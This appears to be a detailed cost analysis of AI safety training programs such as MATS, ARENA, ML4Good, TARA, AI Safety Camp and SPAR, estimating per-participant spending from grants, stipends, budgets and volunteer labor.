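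Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a grant of £230,010, or about $289,000. It gives no headcount, but LASR Labs mentioned five groups in the previous cohort when it advertised its summer 2024 program. Five groups of three or four people make 15 to 20 participants. For a cohort of that size, the grant would come to £11,500 to £15,300 per participant, or $14,400 to $19,200.

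That figure is grant money per participant from one funder, and it is probably below the full cost. LASR Labs also receives part of a grant to Arcadia Impact, the charity that runs it, which funds other work too. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London* lists that grant at £1,256,600. For a single cohort of 20, the cost per participant would rise by about £6,300 if LASR Labs received a tenth of the grant, and by about £21,000 if it received a third. The estimate therefore depends more on how this grant is divided than on the direct grant to LASR Labs.

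The new stipend also makes the old grant a poor guide to current costs. The grant's £230,010 would pay for 15 stipends of £15,000 and leave £5,010 for food, flights and staff. A budget for a similar program in 2027 should allow at least £15,000 per person, plus staff salaries.

### Pivotal and ERA

Opportunities for Youth's *PivotalResearch Fellowship 2026 in London* (2026) lists a stipend of £8,000 for the shorter Pivotal Research Fellowship, which runs for nine weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Harvard FAS Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* reports that extensions can last up to six months and that 70 percent of the fellows who applied for one in a recent cohort got funding.

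The most useful grant covers a single cohort. Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research Summer Research Fellowship 2024* records 354,860 Swiss francs (about $396,000) but not the number of fellows. The grant would come to $19,800 per fellow for a cohort of 20, or $13,200 for a cohort of 30. If Pivotal's stipend was then close to today's £8,000, a cohort of 30 would have left less than $3,000 per person for staff, an office and everything else, which looks too little.

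It is harder to work out a cost per fellow from Pivotal's next grant, which was for "fellowship programs" with no number of cohorts given. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* now lists the grant at $836,507, down from the original $866,446. That would be about $20,900 per fellow for two cohorts of 20, in line with the 2024 grant, or $13,900 for three cohorts.

ERA, in Cambridge, resembles MATS more closely because it pays for lodging and transport as well as a stipend. Its fellowship lasted eight weeks in 2025 and ten weeks in summer 2026, according to the dates in C2D3's *ERA*, a notice on a University of Cambridge website.

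Open Philanthropy's *ERA AI Fellowships 2025* records £1,876,458 (about $2.34 million) for two fellowship programs and a conference on technical AI governance. If the conference took a tenth of the money and each program had 30 fellows, the rest would come to £28,100 (about $35,000) per fellow. With 20 fellows in each program, it would be £42,200 (about $53,000). The headcounts and the conference's share are assumptions.

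ERA probably costs about as much per fellow as MATS did in 2024 and 2025, despite being in Cambridge and running for fewer weeks. ERA would need about 42 fellows in each program to bring its cost below $25,000 per fellow.

### Does London cost less than Berkeley?

The best comparison would be between MATS fellows in the two cities, since they get the same program, but Kidd doesn't split the $40,800 figure by city. MATS advertises one stipend for both, so any saving would have to come from housing, food, travel or the office.

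MATS's accounts don't settle the question. In 2024 it spent $133,191 in Europe, less than 5 percent of its total spending, and had one office and two employees there. London then mainly hosted the extension phase. It now also hosts part of the main cohort, and MATS has set up a UK company, so the US filing may no longer show all its spending there.

Stipends are easier to compare. The table converts pounds at $1.30, the rate for an Open Philanthropy grant in March 2025.

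| Program | Stipend | Length | Stipend per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $15,000 | 12 weeks | $1,250 |
| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | £11,000 | 13 weeks | $1,100 |
| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | £8,000 | 9 weeks | $1,160 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | $17,700 | 12 weeks | $1,480 |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | £15,000 | 13 weeks | $1,500 |

The weekly stipends are close, and LASR Labs will pay slightly more than MATS in early 2027. But MATS also pays for housing, which LASR Labs does not. If a room in London costs £300 a week, a LASR Labs participant keeps about $1,110 a week after rent, while a MATS fellow keeps the full $1,480. For donors, housing is an added cost of funding MATS. MATS's program-specific expenses for 2024, which include more than housing, put a rough upper limit on that cost of $6,000 to $17,000 per fellow.

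LASR Labs and Pivotal both work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office with its own funding, so their grants understate what donors spend on each fellow unless the programs pay full rent from their own budgets. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a grant of £1,268,000, or about $1.65 million. If LASR Labs accounted for a tenth of that and had 40 participants over the same period, the office would add about £3,200 per participant.

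London is probably somewhat cheaper than Berkeley, but the published figures can't isolate the effect of the city. LASR Labs saves money mainly by not providing housing, and it could do the same in Berkeley. ERA provides housing, and its costs look much like MATS's. For winter 2027, the choice of track may matter more than the choice of city. MATS's technical and non-technical compute ceilings differ by $22,200 per fellow, which is more than LASR Labs's entire stipend.

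## Bootcamps and part-time local courses

Unlike LASR Labs, ARENA houses its participants in London but pays them no stipend. According to grant records, a place cost about £7,500 ($9,600) in autumn 2024 and about £10,000 ($12,300) in the next three cohorts. ML4Good runs residential camps of eight to ten days for roughly €1,500 to €2,000 per person. TARA taught just over half of ARENA's curriculum on Saturdays for A$899 (about US$590) per participant, but a group that had to pay its organizers and rent its rooms would spend closer to A$2,400.

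### ARENA's grants and cohorts

ARENA numbers its cohorts, which makes it fairly easy to match them to grants. ARENA 4.0 ran from September 2 to October 4, 2024, with 33 participants. Open Philanthropy had granted £245,895 that July, or £7,451 ($9,645) per participant.

This assumes that the grant paid only for ARENA 4.0 and that ARENA 4.0 had no other funding. The first assumption fits the dates, since ARENA 3.0 had finished months earlier and the next grant came only in January 2025. The second is less certain, because some money from a November 2023 Open Philanthropy grant may still have been paying staff.

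The January 2025 grant covered more than one cohort. Open Philanthropy first published it as £817,200, and Longterm Wiki lists the amended amount of £845,790. ARENA then ran three cohorts in ten months, with 28 participants in spring 2025, 27 that autumn, and 29 in January and February 2026. It described the last as arguably the most successful of "our 2025 grant period", so the grant probably paid for all three. The table shows how the cost per participant changes with the number of cohorts the grant covered.

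| Grant | Cohorts it paid for | Participants | Grant money per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | ARENA 4.0 | 33 | £7,450 ($9,650) |
| January 2025 | ARENA 5.0 to 7.0 (most likely) | 84 | £10,070 ($12,350) |
| January 2025 | ARENA 5.0 and 6.0 only | 55 | £15,380 ($18,860) |
| January 2025 | ARENA 5.0 to 8.0 | 111 | £7,620 ($9,340) |

The amendment hardly matters here, because it adds only £340 per participant.

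On the most likely reading, the cost per participant rose by 35 percent between the two grants. The cost per cohort rose by only 15 percent, from £246,000 to £282,000. The rest of the increase comes from smaller cohorts, which averaged 28 people, down from 33.

Housing probably explains part of the 15 percent. Participants in ARENA 4.0 had complained about their accommodation, so ARENA raised the budget and had someone visit each property before the next cohort. For ARENA 7.0, it moved everyone from scattered Airbnbs to a single aparthotel, which it found slightly more expensive. Staff pay may explain some of the rest, since a grant for three cohorts also has to cover the months between them.

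ARENA accepted 102 people for the three cohorts, counting some twice because they deferred, and 84 came. Dividing by acceptances would put the cost per participant at £8,300, almost a fifth too low. Few people leave once they have started. ARENA 8.0, which ran in May and June 2026, began with 27 participants and finished with 26, so its cost per completer would be only 4 percent higher than its cost per starter.

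These figures may also leave out some office costs. ARENA teaches at the London Initiative for Safe AI, the shared office that LASR Labs also uses. If ARENA paid no rent and its use of the office accounted for a tenth of the office's £1,268,000 grant for 2025, the true cost per participant would be about £1,500 higher.

Part of ARENA's money, however, benefits people who never go to London. ARENA publishes its exercises for free, and both TARA and ML4Good use some of them. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, has added a chapter with five new sets of exercises, and ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026. If a tenth of the January 2025 grant went into the curriculum, about £1,000 per participant paid for material that people outside the course can also use.

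Older grants are less useful for estimating cost per participant. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture, which hosted ARENA, $223,569 for the program and made a second grant to AI Safety Support. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* lists two grants, totaling $284,629, for bootcamps in Berkeley and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a student research program. Even if all of that money went to the bootcamps, they cost less per person than ARENA 4.0 as long as they trained at least 30 people.

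### Is ARENA a cheap way to test one's fit?

By the end of ARENA 4.0, two participants had become less certain that AI safety was the right field for them. ARENA's report on the cohort counted this as a benefit, because the program had helped people test their fit "in a comparatively low-cost way".

A commenter disagreed, saying that five weeks with all expenses paid did not seem a particularly cheap way to find out that AI safety isn't for you, compared with a hackathon run by Apart, which organizes short research competitions. The commenter also asked how much funding ARENA had received, since no one could judge its cost-effectiveness without that figure.

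ARENA replied that its marginal cost was low because it pays only for travel and accommodation, not stipends. It also argued that everyone it selects could contribute to the field, that two out of 33 was a low attrition rate, and that it provides four weeks of training and a project, whereas a hackathon is an introduction. The reply included no funding figure, but another commenter then pointed to the £245,895 grant.

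ARENA's claim about marginal cost is plausible. If a room costs £300 a week for five weeks, and travel and extra food cost £500 each, one more participant would cost £2,500. With an aparthotel at £100 a night instead, the cost would be about £4,500. Both figures are well below the average cost. A stipend at MATS's summer 2026 rate would add $6,250, more than doubling either figure.

But the commenter wanted to know what the whole program had cost, not the marginal cost. If those prices are about right, travel and housing came to between £70,000 and £126,000 for each of the 2025 grant's cohorts. That leaves £156,000 to £212,000 per cohort for teaching, other staff, computing, the office and the curriculum, all of which must be paid for before an extra participant can be added cheaply.

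The marginal cost also stays low only while there is room. ARENA had about 570 applications for its summer 2026 cohort, so it could easily find more participants. But four people in that cohort complained that the office had become too crowded to concentrate in, and ARENA found that summer demand for group housing in London pushes up prices.

ARENA's selectivity is a good reason to value it as training, but a weak reason to value it as a way for participants to test their fit for AI safety. People who might well decide against the field gain the most from testing their fit, and ARENA tries to admit people who are likely to pursue it. Participants in ARENA 4.0 already rated their confidence that AI safety was right for them at 7.7 out of 10 on the first day, and at 8.2 by the end.

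The commenter seems right about the fit test, but ARENA also seems right that a hackathon can't replace the rest of its program. Someone unsure about the field could start with a weekend hackathon but would learn little about how it feels to do the work for a month.

### ML4Good's short camps

At ML4Good's bootcamps, about 20 people share a house and get a general introduction to AI safety, with some coding and some governance. Carolina Oliveira, who worked at ML4Good when Gergő Gaspar interviewed her, said the founder had tried hackathons, online courses and talks before settling on bootcamps as the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to the field. That is some evidence that hackathons are less cost-effective than bootcamps, but Oliveira gave no numbers and was not at ML4Good when the founder made the comparison.

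Oliveira did give numbers for the camps themselves:

| Camp | Cost | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest mentioned | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Average budget | €30,000 | about 20 | €1,500 |
| Most expensive | €40,000 | 26 | €1,540 |

ML4Good planned the most expensive camp for 30 people. If all 30 had attended and the total cost had stayed the same, the camp would have cost €1,330 per participant.

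Staff, including a teacher, two to four teaching assistants and sometimes a cook, are the largest expense at a camp, followed by the venue. Venues cost much more in the UK than in Brazil or Colombia, so the average cost depends partly on where ML4Good runs its camps each year.

ML4Good spends very little on travel. It covers room, board and tuition but expects participants to pay their own fares unless they need help, which it caps at €180 each. Even if all 20 participants claimed the maximum, it would spend €3,600. The camps are regional, so most people don't need a long flight. ARENA, by contrast, has brought participants to London from India, the Philippines and Argentina.

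The €30,000 probably leaves out the cost of ML4Good's two full-time staff, who were organizing 12 camps that year. If they cost €60,000 each, they would add €10,000 per camp, or €500 per participant, raising the average to about €2,000.

The grants support a figure close to this. Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025) records a grant of £114,504 (about $140,000) in January 2025. The page doesn't give the number of camps, but at €30,000 each the grant would pay for four or five, well short of a year's program. Good Ventures lists a further £709,496 (about $955,000) over two years. The two grants total exactly £824,000, so they may be parts of one funding request.

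If ML4Good keeps running 12 camps of 20 people a year, the second grant will cover 480 participants at £1,480 each. Counting the January grant as well, but no extra camps, raises this to £1,720. The range in euros is €1,730 to €2,010, at about €1.17 to the pound.

One camp in 2024 cost slightly more. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Germany ML4Good Bootcamp 2024* (2024) records €53,000 for a ten-day camp in Germany. SWE to MLE's *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's blog post, counts 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organizers and a cook. The €53,000 comes to €2,120 per participant. Oliveira thought the early camps probably cost more because ML4Good organized them one at a time.

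ARENA costs about eight times as much per participant as ML4Good's average budget, but it lasts about four times as long. It therefore costs about twice as much per day, before adding the cost of ML4Good's full-time staff. ML4Good still runs short camps, with nine-day ones scheduled in France for September and October 2026.

### What TARA spent

TARA spent A$18,880 on its first cohort in 2025, which is A$899 (about US$590) for each of the 21 people who started and A$994 (about US$650) for each of the 19 who completed the course. The conversions use the rate of 65 US cents per Australian dollar implied by TARA's budget in the two currencies.

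The organizers estimated the cost of each additional participant at A$382. If that held for all 21 people, about A$8,000 of the spending rose with the number of participants and about A$10,900 was fixed, mostly for the remote teaching assistant. A 28-person cohort with the same assistant would therefore have cost about A$770 per person.

TARA's deposit scheme cost it nothing. TARA collected A$3,150 in bonds and paid out A$3,135, because the bonds forfeited by the two people who didn't finish covered the A$15 bonus for each person who did.

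The original budget shows what the money was for. Kyriacos, in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, asked for US$14,901 to train 25 people:

| Item | Budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assistants | $5,915 | 40% |
| Room hire | $3,380 | 23% |
| Food on Saturdays | $3,169 | 21% |
| Computing credits | $2,438 | 16% |

Food and computing come to $224 (A$344) per person, close to the marginal cost TARA later reported. The budget includes no pay for an organizer, although the proposal lists a project lead and a four-person technical committee.

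### What free rooms and volunteers hid

The company Bellroy lent TARA an office in Melbourne, and the Sydney Knowledge Hub provided the other venue. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* notes that the organizers were either volunteers or paid from other grants, and that the cost per participant would otherwise have been "much higher".

Based on the room-hire budget, a reasonable estimate for the cost of the venues is about A$5,200. This may be slightly high for a cohort in two cities, since Kyriacos had planned for three.

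Teaching may also cost more in future. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* advertised a teaching job for TARA's second round of 2026 at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks that is A$14,560, or A$5,500 more than the original budget for teaching assistants.

The organizers' time is the hardest cost to estimate because TARA didn't publish their hours. TARA announced the program seven weeks before it began, so the organizers worked for at least 21 weeks. Suppose they worked 20 hours a week between them, or 420 hours in total, and that a paid replacement would earn A$50 an hour.

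| Cost | Total | Per starter | Per completer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash spending | A$18,880 | A$899 | A$994 |
| Room hire | A$5,200 | A$250 | A$270 |
| Teacher at 2026 pay | A$5,500 | A$260 | A$290 |
| Organizers | A$21,000 | A$1,000 | A$1,110 |
| **Total** | **A$50,600** | **A$2,410** | **A$2,660** |

A group that had to pay for everything would spend about 2.7 times what TARA did, or US$1,570 per starter. Free venues save much less money than free labor from organizers. The total would fall to about A$1,900 per starter if the organizers worked half as many hours, and rise to about A$3,400 if they worked twice as many.

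In a comment on the report, a member of TARA's team estimated that in-person fellowships cost 5 to 15 times as much as the TARA model, and that the first cohort might have been more than 20 times cheaper than those fellowships because of unpaid help. A comparison with ARENA supports these estimates fairly well. ARENA cost 16 to 21 times as much as TARA did in cash, and 6 to 8 times as much as TARA would have cost with everyone paid.

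### One curriculum, taught two ways

The six- to eightfold figure still overstates the price difference for the same amount of teaching, because TARA taught less than ARENA, covering roughly one ARENA day each Saturday.

| Topic | ARENA | TARA in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basics of neural networks | 5 days, optional | 3 Saturdays |
| How language models work internally | 5 days | 5 Saturdays |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 days | None |
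| Testing models | 5 days | 3 Saturdays |
| Project | 5 days | 3 Saturdays |
| **Total** | **25 days** | **14 Saturdays** |

TARA left out reinforcement learning for lack of time, and several participants asked for it afterwards. TARA estimated that the full curriculum would take 25 Saturdays, or nearly six months.

Per day of curriculum, ARENA cost about $390 to $490 per participant. TARA cost $42 in cash, or about $110 if everyone had been paid. The fairest comparison uses the $110 figure, which makes ARENA about 3.5 to 4.5 times as expensive. Even this may slightly favor TARA, since its participants could miss four of the 14 Saturdays and still count as completers, while average daily attendance at ARENA 5.0 was 96 percent.

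Most of the remaining cost difference between ARENA and TARA comes from bringing people to London and supporting them there. Kyriacos had considered running TARA as a full-time bootcamp and expected flights and housing to multiply the budget by five to ten. With 25 participants and volunteer organizers, that would have been about $3,000 to $6,000 per person. Adding paid staff, as ARENA has, could plausibly make up most of the difference between that and ARENA's $9,600 to $12,300.

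Whether London is worth the extra money depends on what participants get from it. Both programs give participants a reason to keep going. A participant in ARENA 8.0 wrote that the main benefit was structure and motivation, more than faster learning. TARA's participants put their chances of finishing the curriculum alone at 42 percent on average, and 19 of the 21 finished the shorter course. Meeting in person once a week seems to be enough to keep participants motivated.

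Contact with researchers is harder to provide at a Saturday course in Melbourne than at a bootcamp in London. ARENA 4.0 participants most often named meeting talented, like-minded people as the most valuable thing they gained. ARENA 7.0 participants rated the value of working in the London office at 9.9 out of 10, and one doubted they would have succeeded remotely. TARA's organizers listed guest talks and introductions to researchers as things they should add. They could hold some of these online at little cost, but lunch conversations with people from several research groups are difficult to reproduce that way.

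ARENA and TARA taught different people, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. ARENA used a coding test and interviews to choose 33 people from about 350 applicants for its 2024 cohort. TARA chose 21 of 46 applicants on written applications alone, and some participants found that differences in skill held back their work in pairs. TARA's organizers judge that it keeps at least 70 percent of the quality of existing programs. The surveys can't confirm this, because ARENA asked participants to rate their skills before and after the program, while TARA asked whether they could explain each week's material to a newcomer.

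Many of TARA's participants could not have gone to London, because they had jobs, degrees or families at home. For them, the alternative to TARA was probably studying alone. A funder's choice between the formats therefore partly determines who gets trained.

### TARA's larger cohorts

TARA has grown quickly since 2025. It opened its 2026 program to the whole Asia-Pacific region, and by the last call for applications Kyriacos had accepted about 75 people in six cities, with nine places left. For the second round of 2026, Broeren listed 12 possible cities, from Auckland to Delhi.

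A larger cohort should reduce some costs per participant, but it may not reduce the cost of teaching. If one teacher can look after 28 people, a cohort of 84 needs three teachers at A$14,560 each, or A$520 per participant. Adding the earlier marginal cost of A$382 for food, computing and similar expenses gives A$902 per participant, compared with A$899 for the first cohort.

Any large saving would have to come from the organizers' time. If the same 420 hours of work could serve 84 people instead of 21, the cost of organizing would fall from A$1,000 to A$250 per person. This is optimistic, because every new city needs a venue and someone to open it on Saturday morning. The Singapore program's minimum budget of US$15,304, which includes no pay for its directors, is about as much as Kyriacos requested for the entire first TARA.

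## Remote project programs

Remote project programs don't pay for venues, lodging or travel, so organizers' pay and stipends make up almost all of their cash cost. AI Safety Camp spent about $980 per participant on its 2025 edition, or about $590 without stipends. SPAR probably cost less than that until 2026, when Kairos decided to give it more staff and computing. Both programs also rely on skilled work that they pay little or nothing for.

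### AI Safety Camp's budgets and accounts

In late 2023, AI Safety Camp asked donors to fund its tenth edition and published two possible budgets. The smaller budget covered two organizers for four months, just long enough to start the projects, after which the teams would work on their own. The larger one covered three organizers for six months and stipends for about 165 people. The tenth edition ran from January to April 2025, and Remmelt Ellen, one of the organizers, later posted its cost.

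| | Cheaper budget | Fuller budget | Edition 10, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' pay | $56,000 | $126,000 | $110,000 |
| Stipends | None | $185,000 | $76,000 |
| Software and reimbursements | $2,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| **Total** | **$58,000** | **$313,000** | **$189,000** |
| Participants | Not given | 165 | 192 |
| Average cost | – | $1,900 | $980 |

The count of 192 comes from *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, a post by another of the organizers. It is the number of people the project leads accepted out of 420 applicants, and it is unclear from the post whether it includes the leads themselves. Adding the leads of all 32 projects would lower the average to about $840. If the 192 includes them but one in ten of the 192 never turned up, the average would be about $1,090.

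Most of the people accepted probably took part. AI Safety Camp (2025) names about 130 people in 19 of its final team lists, or nearly seven per team, while 192 people in 32 projects would average six. This is a rough check, and the lists may include some people who left early.

The camp spent about half as much per person as the fuller budget allowed, and stipends account for roughly four-fifths of the difference. The budget included an average of $1,120 per person for stipends, but the camp spent about $400 per person on them.

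Hardly anyone received $400, though. A project lead could get $1,500 and a team member $1,000, and fees added 9 percent. AI Safety Camp paid leads first, then team members in low-income countries. At those rates, $76,000 would pay just under 60 people, so around 70 percent of participants got nothing. The camp estimated that stipends for the remaining team members would cost no more than $78,000, which would have raised the average cost to about $1,400.

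An estimate based on donations would be much lower. The same appeal lists $103,000 in donations for edition 10, or $540 per participant. The camp must have covered the rest with other money, such as reserves. Ellen announced in 2024 that the camp had found funds for edition 10 salaries and for back pay. If the $110,000 in salaries includes any of that back pay, edition 10 cost somewhat less than the figure in the accounts.

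### What one more project costs

For edition 11, the camp told donors how many projects it could host at four funding levels. It also expected to have at least $21,000 left from earlier editions, which is added to each request in the table.

| Request | With the surplus | Projects | Average per project | Cost of each extra project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $36,000 | 10 | $3,600 | – |
| $40,000 | $61,000 | 25 | $2,440 | $1,670 |
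| $70,000 | $91,000 | 35 | $2,600 | $3,000 |
| $300,000, with stipends | $321,000 | 40 | $8,030 | – |

The same two organizers can run the first extra projects, so with six people on a team, the marginal cost is about $280 per participant. Going from 25 to 35 projects requires a third organizer, which raises the marginal cost to about $500 per participant.

Those figures apply when the camp adds a whole project. Adding a person to an existing team costs almost nothing unless that person gets a stipend. One team in edition 10 had three members and another had 23, but the larger team may have needed little more of the organizers' time. Giving feedback on proposals limits the camp's size, and in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, Linsefors called it the biggest bottleneck. Every applicant who wants to lead a project gets individual feedback, including those the camp turns down.

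The last step in the table adds $230,000, all of which the camp assigns to stipends. With fees, a stipend costs $1,635 for a lead and $1,090 for a team member, so the money would pay 40 leads and about 150 team members, at an average of $1,200 each. A team member's stipend costs at least twice as much as everything else the camp would spend to add that person.

The camp argues that stipends keep people committed, let them skip side jobs, and save organizers enough work to host five more projects. Chris Leong, who led a project, wrote that the stipend reduced his worries about money and helped him concentrate. Tristan Williams, another lead, thought people could reasonably doubt whether stipends were worth paying, but not whether the organizers should be paid.

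Most participants in Edition 10 joined without a stipend, which gives Williams some support. But the number of participants doesn't show how many people stayed away because they couldn't afford to join. Giving stipends first to leads and people in low-income countries seems a sensible compromise. A team member who works ten hours a week for 14 weeks on $1,000 gets about $7 an hour, which matters much more in some countries than in others.

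The edition 11 figures also assume low pay for the organizers. Under the $40,000 request, Ellen and his colleague Robert Kralisch would have received $30,500 each, while the three organizers of edition 10 averaged nearly $36,700. At the camp's rate of $7,000 a month, $30,500 pays for a little over four months of work, but the season lasts more than eight months, from planning in August to the end of the projects in April.

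### Editions 11 and 12

AI Safety Camp's 11th edition, which ran from January to April 2026, lists 27 public projects. It doesn't seem to have a spending report or participant count yet, but its income gives some idea of the scale.

Donors gave about $45,000 for the edition through Manifund, slightly more than the camp needed for 25 projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also promised to match up to $110,000 of further donations. AI Safety Camp wrote that this matching money was for stipends in low-income countries, reimbursements and a $10,000 raise in salaries, and that donors had given $20,000 toward the match so far.

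With the $21,000 surplus, the camp had at least $86,000 for edition 11. That is about $3,200 per project, or $530 per participant if teams again averaged six people. The true cost could easily be higher, because the camp kept raising matched donations after that.

For the next edition, Ellen asked for up to $126,000 for the basic program and another $54,000 for longer-term planning and an additional organizer (*12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*). If edition 12 has as many participants as edition 11 probably had, the basic budget comes to about $780 per participant.

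The basic budget includes up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, which the earlier budgets did not list. For a team of six, that is less than $170 per person. The winter 2027 compute allowance lets a MATS fellow on a technical track spend that much in less than half a day.

The camp may not have raised the full amount. Manifund recorded about $40,000 in donations for edition 12, and a later version of the appeal listed $50,000 in matching money still available, down from $90,000. If the fund matched all $40,000, the camp had about $80,000 before any other income, or just under two-thirds of the basic budget.

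### Edition 9 with its organizers paid

The camp can look cheap when its organizers are unpaid, as in Edition 9 in early 2024. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, the camp froze $255,000, including a year's salary for three staff, because it might have had to return the money to FTX's creditors. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linda Linsefors and Ellen ran the next edition as volunteers.

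The camp's organizers had $99,000 for stipends and nothing for salaries. In January 2024 they counted 130 participants in 26 projects, but after the edition ended, Linsefors put the number at 159. The first count may have left out the 26 project leads, who would bring the total to 156.

The table uses 159 people and assumes that the camp spent all $99,000 on stipends, plus $2,000 on software. The stipend assumption is probably close, because Linsefors reported that the stipend fund was empty or nearly empty by the end.

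| Paid work by each of the two organizers | Organizers' pay | Total cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as budgeted | $0 | $101,000 | $640 |
| 4 months | $56,000 | $157,000 | $990 |
| 6 months | $84,000 | $185,000 | $1,160 |
| 8.5 months, the full season | $119,000 | $220,000 | $1,380 |

With 130 participants, each figure would be 22 percent higher.

The volunteers' work was therefore worth about $350 to $750 per participant. The camp thought it would need at least four months, and that budget included no support once the projects had begun. Six months is probably more accurate, and it gives a total close to the $189,000 that the camp spent a year later. So edition 10 seems to have cost more mainly because the camp paid its organizers, although it spent less on stipends.

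Donors may have paid for some of this volunteer work, since the camp later found money for back pay. But a funder could not expect the organizers to work unpaid again. They wrote that they had no savings left to run another edition without pay and would have to stop if they got no funding. Restarting the camp after they had taken other jobs would have cost more than keeping it going.

### The work of project leads

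It was unusual for the organizers to be volunteers, but the camp depends on cheap labor from its project leads every year. A lead proposes a project, develops a plan with the organizers, interviews applicants, chooses a team and then works with it for three months.

This arrangement saves the organizers a lot of time. In the first five camps, they chose the participants themselves, then helped them come up with projects and form teams. Reviewing applications took more of their time than any other part of running the camp. Since edition 8, the leads have done most of that work, and the camp has grown much larger. The leads accepted 192 people for edition 10 alone, compared with a total of 251 participants in the first eight editions.

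The older format probably cost several times as much per person. In 2021 the camp received $120,000 in grants. If it spent all of that on one edition of average size, about 31 people, the cost was around $3,800 each. This estimate is rough because the grants may have covered more than one edition and the camp doesn't give a separate headcount for that year.

A lead who spends 30 hours on planning and interviews, then ten hours a week for 14 weeks, works 170 hours. At the $50 an hour used earlier for SPAR's mentors, that time is worth $8,500. For 32 leads, the total is $272,000, or about $1,400 per participant. That is more than the whole cash cost of edition 10. The leads' stipends covered less than a fifth of the value of their time.

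But adding the full $272,000 to the camp's costs would be misleading, because most leads are pursuing their own ideas and gain several collaborators they might otherwise have struggled to find. Some would have done the work anyway. The figure is more useful as a warning to anyone copying the format, who would need to find dozens of people willing to lead projects for $1,500 or less.

The camp can find project leads partly because it accepts people whom other programs would not use as mentors. Williams doubted that he had enough experience to lead a project at SPAR. Linsefors argued that MATS has to make the most of a small group of well-known mentors, while the camp draws on a much larger group and so does not compete for those mentors' time. If she is right, the field gives up less for an hour of a camp lead's time than for an hour of a MATS mentor's.

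The disadvantage is that participants may get little expert guidance. *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* describes mentorship as a bonus rather than a core part of the lead's job. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended against a grant because he was unexcited by almost all the research directions and leads. Linsefors replied that the camp sets a minimum standard and expects people to disagree about which projects are good. She also thought many participants would learn more from an imperfect project than from working alone.

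Habryka's objection is partly about cost, because stricter selection takes more paid time. For edition 11, Kralisch alone evaluated 31 proposals and accepted 19. The camp wants to examine the assumptions behind each project more closely, which may be a good use of money but would raise the cost per place. The camp commissioned Arb Research to study whether the current projects turn participants into researchers.

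### SPAR before and after 2026

SPAR also relies on outside mentors to supply the projects and choose the participants, but its mentors are usually more experienced. In the spring 2026 round, they came from organizations such as Google DeepMind, the research institute RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. Mentors get help with their research and practice at managing people.

Kairos designed SPAR to have a low marginal cost. Each additional mentor brings a project and may take on several mentees, and Kairos can use the same website, application form and schedule for everyone. Mentors also review the applications for their own projects. This allowed SPAR to grow to more than 300 mentees by autumn 2025 with very few staff.

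According to Kairos (2026), the organization had only three people in January 2026, and they also ran the Pathfinder Fellowship. If each of them cost $125,000 a year and spent half their time on SPAR, a six-month round with 300 mentees would have cost about $94,000 in staff time, or $310 per mentee. The figure would be $160 per mentee if they spent a quarter of their time on SPAR, and $630 if they spent all of it.

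These guesses cover only staff, not computing, software or outside help. They still suggest that SPAR spent less cash per person than AI Safety Camp. Most of the difference may come from scale, since SPAR's staff costs were probably similar to the camp's $110,000 but covered over 100 more people.

The mentors' time doesn't become cheaper in the same way. By the earlier estimate, it was worth $350 to $1,750 per mentee in spring 2025, when SPAR had about four mentees for each mentor. At that ratio, a round of 500 mentees needs 125 mentors, who would give time worth $175,000 to $875,000. Kairos doesn't pay for this time, so its marginal cost can stay low as the mentors' donated work increases.

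Screening applications adds another cost, which can grow even if the number of places doesn't. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and Kairos thinks many of the additional ones were of lower quality. At ten minutes each, screening all 6,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. Kairos is now automating much of its screening.

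In 2026 Kairos decided to stop trying to keep SPAR's computing and other variable costs low, though it still wants to use its staff's time efficiently. It has hired a new lead for SPAR and plans to add research managers to support newer or less experienced mentors. It also wants to give mentees more help and follow up with them afterwards.

This makes sense if good mentors are becoming harder to find. A research manager can help a less experienced researcher run a project well, so SPAR can accept mentors it might otherwise have turned down. Kairos would then be paying for some of the guidance it used to get free from senior researchers. AI Safety Camp already accepts less experienced leads but can't afford to give them this much support.

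Kairos advertises a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000 for its generalist roles, and more in expensive cities. If research managers are paid the same, each one would add $105 to $145 per mentee to a six-month round of 500 people, before taxes and benefits. Kairos doesn't say how many managers it wants or give a compute budget, so the following example is only illustrative.

| Item, for one round of 500 mentees | Cost | Per mentee |
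|---|---|---|
| A program lead and four research managers, at $150,000 a year each | $375,000 | $750 |
| Computing for 130 projects, at $1,000 each | $130,000 | $260 |
| **Total** | **$505,000** | **$1,010** |

On these assumptions, SPAR would cost about three times as much per person as it did in 2025, but about as much as AI Safety Camp did with its stipends. Computing is the most uncertain cost. Giving each mentee a tenth of the maximum computing budget that MATS set for its autumn 2026 fellows would cost up to $925,000, or $1,850 per mentee, and would raise the total per mentee to $2,600.

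### Why Kairos's $50 million is not SPAR's budget

Kairos announced these plans together with a two-year, $50 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, more than double the two-year grant that MATS received in 2025. Dividing the $50 million by SPAR's mentees would give a misleading cost per participant. With two rounds a year and 500 mentees in each, SPAR would train 2,000 people over the two years, so the result would be $25,000 each. That is more than half the cost of a place at MATS, even though SPAR is online and part-time.

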